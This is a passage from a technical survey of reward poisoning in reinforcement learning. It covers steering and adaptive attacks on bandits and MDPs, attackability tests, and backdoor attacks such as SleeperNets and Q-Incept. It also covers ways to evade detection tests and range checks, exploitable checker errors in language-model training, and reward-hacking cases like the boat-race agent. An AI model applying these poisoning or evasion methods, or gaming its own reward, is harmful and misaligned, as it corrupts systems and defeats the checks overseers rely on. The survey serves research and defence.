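where Q and V are the values under the target policy and m is the required margin. The number μ measures how often the learner reaches state s if it takes action a there and otherwise follows the target. In the example, every visit begins in the same state, so μ is 1 and the reduction is 1.1 − 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.45.

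The attacker can get the same result by changing transitions. If it makes nine in ten visitors bored after they see B, opening with B is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.65. Rakhsha and colleagues construct their transition attacks this way, by sending the learner from unwanted actions towards the state with the lowest value. Such an attack isn't always possible. For example, if every action in every state earns the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. Changing rewards always works if the attacker can set them to any value.

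The smallest change that will steer a learner depends on whether it plans from a model or learns from rewards step by step. A planner calculates its policy from a complete model of the environment, so the attacker alters the model only once, and can make a much smaller change overall by also making the target policy's actions look better. If the learner collects rewards step by step, altering the outcomes of those actions would require a change at nearly every step. In simulations against a no-regret learner, the total change grew in proportion to time when the attacker altered those outcomes, but the average change per step fell towards zero when the attacker left them alone.

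The attacker has to know the true rewards and transitions, but not the learner's algorithm. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to learners that discount future rewards, such as Q-learning. It also finds that changing rewards and transitions together can require less manipulation than changing either alone.

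### Attacks that follow the learner's estimates

A fixed false environment can take a long time to work if the learner explores badly. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. It limits how much the attacker may change any one reward, and measures an attack by how many steps pass before the learner permanently adopts the target policy.

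An attacker who uses fixed false rewards may have to wait a very long time before the learner visits a state where the attacker wants to change its behaviour. For example, suppose the learner moves left or right along a chain of states. If it currently prefers left everywhere and picks a direction at random 10% of the time, it moves right with probability 0.05. Each additional state then multiplies the expected time to reach the right-hand end by about 19.

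An adaptive attacker also sees the learner's current Q-values. It calculates the reward that will make a chosen action look best after one update, if the limit allows. Zhang and colleagues use this to lead the learner to one target state at a time, beginning with the state furthest from the start. Once the learner prefers the desired action there, the attacker moves on to the next target state while preserving the preferences it has already taught.

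For chains and grids, the time the attack takes grows only polynomially with the total number of states, as long as the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the total. For fixed false rewards, the guaranteed upper bound is exponential, which doesn't prove that every fixed attack is slow. The bound also depends on ε-greedy exploration, since a learner that explores efficiently would reach distant states much sooner.

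In a test with five states, the learner deviated from the target policy in about 9,430 of 100,000 steps under a fixed attack and about 30 under an adaptive one. The adaptive attack had an advantage because it could change each reward by up to 1, while the fixed attack was limited to 0.2. When Zhang and colleagues set the limit to 0.1 for both, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones. But in chains of 3 to 12 states, with a limit of 2 for both, the time needed grew with the number of states roughly exponentially for the best fixed attack they found and linearly for the adaptive ones.

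The attacker can use reinforcement learning to choose the false rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained such an attacker, starting from the hand-built adaptive attack with a limit of 1, and reduced the time in the five-state test from about 30 steps to 13. Without that starting point, the trained attacker never got the learner to take all the target actions in their larger tests, probably because the attacker failed to find some of the target states.

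### Unknown learners in an unknown environment

An attacker may know neither the environment nor the learner's algorithm. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dishonest seller who wants to promote a product on a shopping platform. Its attack, U2, works against learners that take turns in the same environment, such as digital assistants that each adapt to a different user.

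The attacker uses the first few learners to explore the environment. It replaces all their rewards with coin flips, so that every action looks equally good. A learner that rarely tried one action could not tell this environment from others in which that action was slightly better or worse. To be reliable in all of them, the learner has to try every action often enough to tell them apart. As it does so, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions.

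After this phase, the attacker knows the environment only approximately, so it chooses a change that would work in every environment consistent with its data. In the clickbait example, it might know that opening with B is worth between 1.08 and 1.12, and opening with A between 0.68 and 0.72. It would then subtract 1.12 − 0.68 + 0.05 = 0.49 from B's reward, instead of 0.45. More exploration would narrow these ranges but require more coin flips. U2 stops exploring once its uncertainty adds less than a chosen limit to the reward change in each later attack.

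Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the number of learners needed for exploration grows only logarithmically with the total number of learners. The average cost per step therefore goes to zero as both the number of learners and the length of each run increase. The only thing the attacker needs to know about the learners is that they reliably find good policies.

### Changing the equilibrium of a game

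When several agents learn from one dataset, an attacker can steer them by making the target action best for each agent whatever the others do. Suppose two shops learn how to set prices from past records. If both charge high prices, each earns 0.8, and if both charge low prices, each earns 0.5. If only one charges a low price, it earns 0.6 and the other earns 0.3. Both charging high prices and both charging low prices are equilibria, because in either case neither shop gains by changing its price alone. An attacker who wants low prices can change the recorded reward for two high prices from 0.8 to 0.55. A low price now looks better whatever the other shop does, so the only equilibrium left in the data is for both to charge low prices, which earns each shop 0.5. The attacker doesn't have to alter any record in which a shop charged a low price. When agents learn live, the attacker may not have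 to alter rewards at all. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an attacker who controls how one agent behaves during training and so changes which policy is best for the other.

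## When is no cheap steering attack possible?

A cheap steering attack needs a false environment where the target action is best and its rewards are unchanged. Such an environment may not exist if the learner assumes that the rewards of different actions follow a common pattern, because the target's true rewards then limit what an attacker can make the learner believe about the other actions.

An environment is attackable for a given target if an attacker can steer any no-regret learner to that target at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If an environment isn't attackable, at least one no-regret learner withstands every such attack.

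### Arms that share features

Suppose every arm of a linear bandit has two features, and the true weights are (0.6, 0.2). The attacker's target arm has features (0.5, 0), so its average reward is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. To keep that reward unchanged, the attacker has to keep the first weight at 0.6, but it can present any second weight, such as −0.3.

| Arm | Features | True average reward | Average reward with weights (0.6, −0.3) |
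|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First rival | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second rival | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.52 | 0.12 |

The attacker can make the second rival look worse than the target, but not the first, whose reward depends only on the first weight.

Reporting a reward of 0 whenever the learner tries the first rival wouldn't help the attacker if the learner fits the weights to all its data. After 990,000 honest rewards from the target and 10,000 false zeros from the rival, a least-squares fit still puts the first weight at 0.58, so the learner's estimated reward is 0.58 for the rival and 0.29 for the target. Because the rival's features are twice the target's, its estimated reward and exploration bonus are always twice as large too. The target can look better only if the estimated weight is negative. Over a million rounds, the attacker would have to change the rewards by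 a total of about 150,000 to push the weight below zero.

A learner that ignores the features has no such protection. UCB1, for example, treats the arms as unrelated, so the false zeros would steer it to the target as in any ordinary bandit. The environment still counts as unattackable because the definition requires only one no-regret learner that resists the attack.

The choice of target also matters. If the attacker wanted to promote the arm with features (0.6, 0.8), it could present the weights (0, 0.65). That arm's reward would still be 0.52, and the other two arms would appear to give no reward.

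Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, turn this reasoning into a test. The test is to find false weights that keep the target's average reward the same and put the target ahead of every rival by the largest possible margin. The weights can have length at most 1, which keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. The environment is attackable exactly when this margin is positive. With only the second rival, the best false weights are (0.6, −0.8), and the margin is 0.3 − (−0.28) = 0.58. Adding the first rival reduces the largest possible margin to −0.3, so the environment is not attackable.

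An arm can protect the learner without being the best one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the true weights are (1, 1), the target has features (0, 1), and two rivals have features (1, 2) and (−1, 2), so the three rewards are 1, 3 and 1. Keeping the target's reward at 1 fixes the second weight at 1. The rivals' rewards then add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which is higher than the target's. Without the third arm, the attacker could present the weights (−2, 1), which make the second arm's reward appear to be 0.

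In an ordinary bandit, the attacker can lower the reward of each non-target arm separately. Wang and colleagues derive from their test that such bandits are always attackable, which agrees with the attacks on UCB and ε-greedy.

### The test for linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the attacker also has to account for the rewards that follow an action. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extend the test to this case. Let φ(s, a) be the features of action a in state s, θₕ the true reward weights at step h, and π† the target policy. The attacker chooses false weights θ†ₕ for each step to make the margin m as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

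1. Q†ₕ(s, π†(s)) ≥ m + Q†ₕ(s, a) for every other action a,
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ,
3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d.

Q† denotes the Q-values under the false weights, and d is the number of features. The first two constraints apply at each step in every state the target policy can reach at that step.

The first constraint makes the target action look best when later rewards are counted. The second leaves the target action's reward unchanged, so the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the false weights. The problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently when the numbers of states and actions are finite. With a single step, it reduces to the test for linear bandits.

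Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that the MDP is attackable if and only if the largest margin is positive. When it is, the attacker reports rewards based on the false weights whenever the learner leaves the target policy, and the attack works as it does in a bandit.

For the other direction, they show that one no-regret learner resists when the largest margin is negative. The learner is LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions. The proof is by contradiction:

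- Suppose a cheap attack makes LSVI-UCB follow the target policy in nearly all episodes. The learner then sees every state and action on the target's path a number of times proportional to T.
- The attacker's total change grows more slowly than T, so its effect on the averages for those actions fades. Working backwards from the last step, the learner's estimates for them approach the true values.
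- The learner keeps choosing the target actions, so its estimates plus bonuses must rank them at least as high as the alternatives. As the bonuses shrink, the estimates come to describe a false environment that satisfies the constraints with a margin of zero or more. But the largest margin was supposed to be negative.

This argument covers any attack on the rewards, including one that changes over time.

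### Limits of the result

A margin of exactly zero is harder to handle. For linear bandits, Wang and colleagues show that LinUCB, the counterpart of UCB, also resists attack here. Its bonus for a rarely chosen rival shrinks more slowly than its bonus for the target, so a target that only ties with a rival can't stay ranked above it. For linear MDPs, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues argue only that no attack of the kind their program describes can succeed at zero, so a different kind of attack might.

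The proof for negative margins also depends on a modified version of LSVI-UCB, which adds a penalty on large weights that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The penalty is meant to keep the length of the estimated weights to at most 1/(2S), where S is the number of states, so that they satisfy the third constraint. It also raises the guaranteed regret from order √T to order T^(3/4).

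This step appears to have a gap. The rest of the proof requires the estimates to approach the true values of the target actions. Because no feature vector is longer than 1, if there are two states and a target action is worth more than 0.25, the weight vector must be longer than the permitted 0.25. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in the bandit proof by limiting the length of the estimate directly.

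The target also prescribes an action for every state it reaches, and a negative margin rules out only that exact policy. An attacker might be equally satisfied with a slightly different one. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to targets that allow several actions in a state, provided that all the permitted policies reach the same states. Otherwise, the attacker has to test the policies one at a time.

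A negative margin rules out only attacks whose total contamination grows more slowly than T, so it may not protect the learner from an adversary who contaminates data at a constant rate.

### Experiments on learned representations

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a method called CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear. They applied the program to the resulting representations, attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes, and compared the outcomes with the program's predictions. They tested 100 representations classed as attackable and 100 classed as robust.

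There were two measures of success. The first was whether the attacker's total change fell below a straight line fitted to the first 500 steps, a sign that the attack needed less change per step over time. The second was whether the learner ended up behaving as the attacker wanted. The table shows how often each measure agreed with the prediction.

| Task | Behaviour the attacker wanted | Attackable: cost levelled off | Attackable: behaviour learned | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: behaviour not learned |
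|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, a running robot | Run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | Climb the wrong hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold it sideways | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Frozen Lake, a grid | Stay away from the goal | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The program predicted most outcomes correctly, but in 7% to 12% of the supposedly robust cases the learner still adopted the attacker's behaviour. This comparison tried only the program's own attack, so the robust cases show only that this attack usually failed.

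The labels "attackable" and "robust" describe representations rather than tasks. CTRL produces a different representation each time it runs, so the same robot could be attackable in one run and robust in another. To get enough examples of both kinds, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues stopped CTRL's training early and tuned its settings by hand. They don't claim that the guarantee carries over to the original task.

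They also tested how errors in the inputs affect the classification, using artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 in the reward weights, the program still classified at least 98% of the clear cases correctly, but accuracy fell to 60% for margins between −0.1 and 0.1. Noise in the transition probabilities changed no classifications, but even a little noise in the features could change many. This matters for learned representations because their features are estimates.

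### Rewards that must stay within a range

The third constraint limits the weights but can still permit impossible rewards, such as a negative number of clicks. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker who has to keep rewards between 0 and 1 can't always steer a learner by changing rewards alone, although an attacker without that limit always can.

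Suppose a visit to a website has two steps. Opening with item A gets 0.3 clicks on average and makes one visitor in ten enthusiastic. Opening with item B gets 0.5 clicks and makes every visitor enthusiastic. At the second step, the site always shows A, which enthusiastic visitors click 90% of the time and other visitors click 10% of the time. The attacker wants the site to open with A.

| What the attacker does when the site opens with B | Apparent value of opening with A | Apparent value of opening with B |
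|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 1.40 |
| Hides every click on B | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Reports a reward of −0.5 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Secretly shows A instead | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Secretly shows A instead and reports no click | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Hiding every click on B isn't enough, because B still leads to more clicks at the second step. Hiding those later clicks would take too many changes, because some visitors also become enthusiastic after A, and the attacker would have to keep falsifying their clicks even after the site adopted the target policy. Raising A's apparent reward at the first step would also require a change in nearly every visit.

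*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* also assumes in its counterexamples that the attacker never interferes when the learner takes the target action. It proves that replacing actions alone isn't always enough, but that replacing actions and falsifying rewards together always is. The combined attack replaces every unwanted action with the target action and reports a reward of 0, as in the last row. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment. Against a learner with regret of order √T, the total amount of manipulation is also of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no attack can achieve a lower order.

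Limits on individual rewards can also protect a learner that chooses combinations of options, as in a combinatorial bandit. For example, a navigation app might choose a route of several roads and then observe the travel time on each. If no road can take more than an hour, an attacker can't make a two-road route look longer than two hours, so it can't steer the app to a route that takes two and a half hours with only a little tampering.

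*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a combinatorial bandit to be attackable. These problems include finding shortest paths, building spanning trees and ranking search results. The paper's definition of attackability is stricter because the attack also has to work within a reasonable time. The paper constructs a case that is attackable only if the attacker knows the environment in advance, so no single attack can succeed in every attackable combinatorial bandit without that knowledge.

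### Limits on the size of each change

An attacker may be able to change every reward, but only slightly. Zhang and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks steer Q-learning one state at a time, also calculate how large each change must be for an attack to succeed. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ and the discount factor is γ, the discounted changes add up to at most Δ/(1 − γ), so in the long run every learned Q-value stays within that distance of its true value.

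Let g be the smallest gap in any state between the best and second-best Q-values. Let G be the largest gap in any state between the best Q-value and that of the target action. There are three thresholds:

| Threshold | Formula | Value for γ = 0.9, g = 0.1, G = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below this, the learner eventually finds the true best policy | (1 − γ)g/2 | 0.005 |
| Below this, the attacker can't make the learner keep to the target policy | (1 − γ)G/2 | 0.02 |
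| Above this, the attacker can make it do so | (1 + γ)G/2 | 0.38 |

The second threshold assumes that the attacker can use the full accumulated change both to raise the target action's Q-value and to lower the rival's. In the example, that closes a gap of 20Δ, so Δ has to be at least 0.02.

The third threshold comes from a fixed attack that raises the Q-values of target actions by x and lowers the others by x. An unwanted action may lead to a state whose value the attack has raised by x, which adds γx to that action's Q-value. To lower the Q-value by x, the attacker must therefore reduce the action's reward by x + γx. A limit of Δ allows x = Δ/(1 + γ), so the attack can close a gap of 2x, or 2Δ/1.9 here. For Δ between 0.02 and 0.38, the thresholds don't determine whether an attack can succeed. The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one here, and 199 times at γ = 0.99.

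Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions are far apart in value. This helps only if the attacker's limit doesn't grow along with the rewards.

These thresholds don't account for the total amount of poisoning. The fixed attack may change the target's own rewards at every step, so an environment can be above the third threshold, Δ₃, without being attackable in the sense used here. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues connect the two results by replacing the limit on the weights in their program with a limit of Δ on each reward change. For an attack with Δ above Δ₃, they give a margin of 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ).

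### Attacks that have to pass a statistical test

Ordinary bandits are always attackable, but many attacks leave traces. As the attacker pushes a rival's average down, the arm's later rewards no longer look like draws from the same distribution as its earlier ones. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the learner a test for such changes. After n trials of an arm, the learner draws an interval around the average observed so far, extending on each side by

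β(n) = σ√(2 ln(π²Nn²/(3δ))/n),

where N is the number of arms and σ measures the noise. If the intervals drawn for one arm at different times have no point in common, the learner raises an alarm. The probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

With ten arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β(n) is 0.36 after one trial and 0.056 after 100. If the learner observes a reward of 0.8 from the first arm it tries, the attacker has to keep that arm's long-run average at about 0.44 or higher to avoid an alarm. The attacker can still promote a target arm with a mean reward of 0.5, but not one with a mean reward of 0.4.

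Wang and colleagues prove that if the first observed reward exceeds the target's average by more than β(1), an undetected attack on UCB1 or ε-greedy will very probably fail or require a total change to the rewards proportional to T. If it exceeds the average by less, an undetected attack succeeds with high probability, with a total change of order log T. Only the first arm matters because the attacker can use its reward as a reference point. The attacker makes the first reward of every other rival look much lower, then subtracts the same amount from all that rival's later rewards.

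The result doesn't hold for every learner. Wang and colleagues construct a logarithmic-regret learner that an undetected attack can almost always steer, whatever the first reward is.

In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test usually detected the attack that Jun and colleagues had designed for UCB before it could succeed. The new attack went undetected to the end of the run.

An attacker who knows the true average rewards can evade the test. If it subtracts 0.4 from every reward of a rival arm with an average reward of 0.8, starting with the first, the observed rewards have the same distribution as unaltered rewards from an arm with an average of 0.4, so no test on those rewards can distinguish the two cases. The test is therefore a problem mainly for attackers who have to learn about the environment during the attack. The attack on linear bandits with unknown weights in *When Are Linear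 Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* is vulnerable to the test because it presents one false environment while it estimates the target's reward and then switches to another.

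## What do experiments with trained agents show?

In experiments, poisoning has made particular neural-network agents fail, sometimes when the attacker changed fewer than one in a thousand training steps. A successful attack doesn't show that two environments were indistinguishable, because a better learner might have told them apart using the same data. An agent that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. These limits also apply to the tests by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues on learned representations and by Yang and colleagues on preference labels.

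### False rewards in control tasks

In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked six standard algorithms that learn with neural networks. The eight tasks included balancing a pole, driving a weak car up a hill and making a simulated robot run. The attacker didn't know which algorithm the agent used.

These attacks present one false MDP, as steering attacks on bandits do. One version penalises the agent whenever it acts like a good policy that the attacker trained beforehand. Another penalises every action that differs from the one a randomly generated policy would choose. As a baseline, Xu and colleagues changed rewards at random steps, which had little effect.

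In Mountain Car, false rewards in 4% of the 80,000 training steps kept one algorithm at the worst possible score throughout training. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, false rewards in 2% of steps had the same effect on another algorithm. Both figures are averages over ten runs.

The share of false rewards was small, but each change could be large. In Mountain Car, the true reward is −1 at every step, and the attacker could change it by up to 2.5. The changes in one episode could total 200, although the best and worst policies differ by only about 100 in reward per episode. A learner given the true reward in advance could have detected every false one, so the true and false environments were easy to tell apart.

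Some of the attacks failed. In the pole-balancing task, Xu and colleagues rewarded the agent with a bonus for following a random policy. Bonuses of any size had no effect, because an agent that keeps the pole up for longer also has more chances to collect them. Penalising the agent for departing from a random policy worked very well in the same task. Someone who tried only the bonus might have concluded that the agent was robust.

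### Backdoors

A backdoor attack changes what an agent does only when a trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the corner of a game screen. The false MDP differs from the true one only in states that contain the trigger, so testing the agent without the trigger does not reveal the attack. Researchers measure how often the agent takes the attacker's target action when the trigger is present, and how well it performs otherwise.

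Earlier attacks such as TrojDRL (2019) give a fixed bonus for the target action in triggered states and a fixed penalty for any other action. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove with two small MDPs that this can fail. In one, the later rewards from another action outweigh the bonus. In the other, the bonuses make the agent choose a slow route over a fast one, so it performs worse even when no trigger is present. For example, if the trigger appears in 1% of steps and the bonus is 40, each extra step adds 0.4 in bonuses on average. A nine-step detour then adds 3.6, so the agent takes it if it loses less than that in ordinary reward.

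The SleeperNets attack adjusts its false rewards as the agent learns. In a triggered state, it cancels out the estimated later rewards so that only the target action counts. It also corrects the preceding reward to keep the agent's ordinary behaviour the same. Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in the poisoned MDP always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is also optimal in the true MDP when the trigger is absent.

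Trained networks only approximate optimal policies, so the proof doesn't guarantee success in practice. In tests on six tasks, including driving, bitcoin trading and two Atari games, agents poisoned by SleeperNets responded to the trigger as the attacker intended 100% of the time. They also earned at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return. A version of TrojDRL that couldn't control the agent's actions succeeded between 57% and 99.8% of the time. SleeperNets paused poisoning whenever its success rate reached 100%, and in the bitcoin task it poisoned 0.0006% of steps.

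### When false rewards must stay in range

The SleeperNets attack can require very large false rewards. In the game Q\*bert, unpoisoned rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks produced rewards from about −5 to +6. A simple range check would detect the rewards outside 0 to 1.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) proves that both attacks can fail if false rewards must stay within the range of the real rewards. Suppose the target action ends the task with no reward, while another action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, those later rewards are worth 99. The attacker can offer at most 1 for the target action, so the agent should ignore the trigger.

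The paper's own attack, Q-Incept, also falsifies the record of what the agent did. It selects steps in which the agent's action turned out well, adds the trigger and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns from the false record that the target action leads to good results. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, averaged over five training runs for the tests with limited rewards.

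| Task | Steps poisoned, limited rewards | SleeperNets, unlimited rewards (2024) | SleeperNets, limited rewards | TrojDRL, limited rewards | Q-Incept, limited rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | Not tested | 0% | 4.4% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | Not tested | 11.3% | 13.5% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | Not tested | 0.1% | 5.6% | 93.2% |
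| Merging on a highway | 10% | 100% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 61.6% |
| Driving a robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 100% |

In Frogger, limiting the rewards stopped the two older attacks almost completely but did nothing against Q-Incept. More poisoning doesn't always raise the success rate. SleeperNets succeeded 46% of the time with 0.1% of Frogger steps poisoned, but never with 0.3% poisoned.

The success rates from 2022 and 2024 are out of date because the attackers in those experiments could use rewards far outside the range of unpoisoned rewards. The proofs about fixed rewards are still valid.

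### Backdoors in robots

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, early 2026) tests backdoors in robots. The attacker supplies the simulator in which the agent trains but cannot see or change the agent's rewards. If the agent does not take the attacker's chosen action when a trigger appears, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while. Random actions nearly always earn less, so the agent learns to take the chosen action when it sees the trigger.

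With 1% of steps poisoned, this attack succeeded between 92% and 98.5% of the time on three simulated robots, with little or no loss of ordinary performance. Two other attacks, SleeperNets and TrojDRL, succeeded at most 7.5% and 66% of the time, respectively. Their poor results may partly reflect the fact that both were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions, and the researchers had to adapt them to robots with continuous actions such as motor forces. Two physical robots also reacted to the trigger in recorded runs, but the reported success rates for these tasks, 92% and 93%, come from simulation.

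*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often backdoor attacks succeeded on a physical robot that navigates by camera and laser scanner. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which changed the camera image but not the laser readings. With 5% of training steps poisoned, SleeperNets succeeded in 21% of trials and TrojDRL in 35%. A new attack, which trained the agent on many variations of the patch, succeeded in 83.5%. Without the patch, the poisoned robot reached its goal in 89% of trials, compared with 91% for an unpoisoned one. SleeperNets can therefore appear infallible or weak depending on the agent, the task and what the attacker controls.

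Other attacks plant backdoors in recorded data. *CS-GBA* (2026) tests one on three offline algorithms with 5% of the records poisoned, half the share used by an earlier attack, BAFFLE.

### Learners that adapt to poisoned rewards

In-context reinforcement learning uses a trained model that chooses each action based on a record of its recent actions and rewards, without changing its parameters. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tests whether such a model can learn to cope with false rewards.

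The model is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its developers first trained it on many bandit problems to predict the best arm from a record of past choices. They then trained it alongside a population of attackers that each tried to lower the model's true reward. During this stage, the developers still gave the model the correct answer for each problem.

Each test problem had five arms. Their true average rewards were drawn at random between 0 and 1, and individual rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker controlled 40% of rewards. Choosing arms at random for all 500 rounds would give an expected regret of about 167. The table shows the measured regret in true rewards, averaged over ten repetitions.

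| Learner | Honest rewards | Random shift for each arm | Attacker trained against this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| UCB with trimmed means | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| Transformer before adversarial training | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Transformer after adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Adversarial training reduced the transformer's regret under attack by more than half, while its regret with uncorrupted rewards rose slightly. But the training didn't help against random shifts, which now did more damage than the trained attacker. This suggests that the model had learned what its attackers usually do.

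The result is consistent with the limits on learning under contamination. According to the formula of Agrawal and colleagues, an unrestricted adversary can hide a gap of up to 0.58 between two arms when contamination is 40% and the standard deviation is 0.3. The two best arms differ by more than that in only about 1% of the test problems. But the attackers in the experiment added a fixed amount to each arm's reward whenever they had control. An arm's rewards therefore formed two groups, with 60% around the true average and 40% around a false one. A learner that knows this pattern can tell which group is uncorrupted if the two are far enough apart. The study's theoretical argument also assumes that the true averages can still be identified.

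An attacker that adapted to the model's past choices did much more damage. It raised the regret of a model trained only against fixed attackers to 88. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37 but raised regret with honest rewards from about 14 to 21. The trained attackers weren't the worst possible. The attacker trained against the robust transformer caused Thompson sampling a regret of 106, more than the 94 caused by the attacker trained against Thompson sampling itself.

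The method also worked in MDPs. In a grid with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, adversarial training raised the transformer's reward under attack from 144 to 242 per episode but lowered its reward without an attack from 307 to 267.

Adversarial training requires good examples of what to do. When the developers replaced 30% of the correct answers in the bandit problems with the second-best arm, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41.

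### Wrong rewards in language-model training

Developers also train language models with automatic checkers, which give a reward of 1 for an answer they accept and 0 otherwise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares 58 studies of wrong rewards in such training, most of which examine accidental errors rather than attacks.

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, whatever the answers look like. A right answer is then more likely than a wrong one to earn a reward by

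1 − a − b.

If right and wrong answers earn rewards equally often, two environments that differ only in which answers are right produce the same data, and models in experiments don't learn. Training makes the model worse if wrong answers earn rewards more often than right ones.

If corrupted rewards still favor correct answers on average, theory predicts that the model learns more slowly. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a model improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also finds that this kind of noise can mainly affect the speed of learning.

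But another model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed. Right answers still earned rewards 70% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, so the data contained the information the model needed, and the failure came from how that model learned. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds similar differences between models, although most stayed close to their normal performance with up to 30% of labels wrong.

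Errors that a model can trigger are more dangerous than random ones. In one test, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. This kind of error has the same effect as a steering attack. When the checker made the error only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the model's task is to carry out a series of replacements, but the checker looks only at the last pair in the final answer. An answer that gets only that pair right therefore earns the same reward as a correct one. The model can learn to prefer the correct answer only from separate audits, which check every replacement in the final answer.

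## What can a learner do when any reward reading may be false?

If a faulty checker or sensor makes the same mistake every time, collecting more readings doesn't reveal it. Earlier limits mostly rest on the assumption that some share of the readings for each action is uncorrupted. Without that assumption, a learner needs some other information it can trust.

### Rewards that are wrong in certain states

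Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model such mistakes with a corrupt reward MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with a corruption function C, which turns the true reward of each state s into the reward the learner observes there:

observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s).

The learner does not know the true rewards or C, and neither changes over time. A state is corrupt if its observed reward differs from its true one.

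A false reward reading may come from an attacker or an accident. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. In a real experiment with a boat-racing game, the agent found that it could score points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

In a corrupt state, effectively every reading is contaminated. Trimmed means limit the influence of extreme readings, but they don't help in the shower because every reading there is the same.

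### Reversing the true rewards

Suppose that the true rewards can take any values between 0 and 1, and that C can be any function. For every environment with true rewards R and corruption function C, there is then a reversed one with

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x).

The observed reward in the reversed environment is C⁻ₛ(1 − R(s)) = Cₛ(R(s)), the same as in the original. The transitions are also the same, so the two environments are an indistinguishable pair, and any policy behaves identically in both.

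At every step, the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. If a policy earns G in the original over t steps, it therefore earns t − G in the reversed environment. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the original and m the least. The most that any policy can earn in the reversed environment is t − m, so the policy's two regrets add up to

(M − G) + (t − m − (t − G)) = M − m.

Every policy therefore has a regret of at least (M − m)/2 in one of the two environments, which is half the largest regret any policy could have in the original environment. Applying this to the environment where M − m is largest gives the No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues: every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

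Suppose the robot can spend each step in the shower or the kitchen.

| | Shower | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
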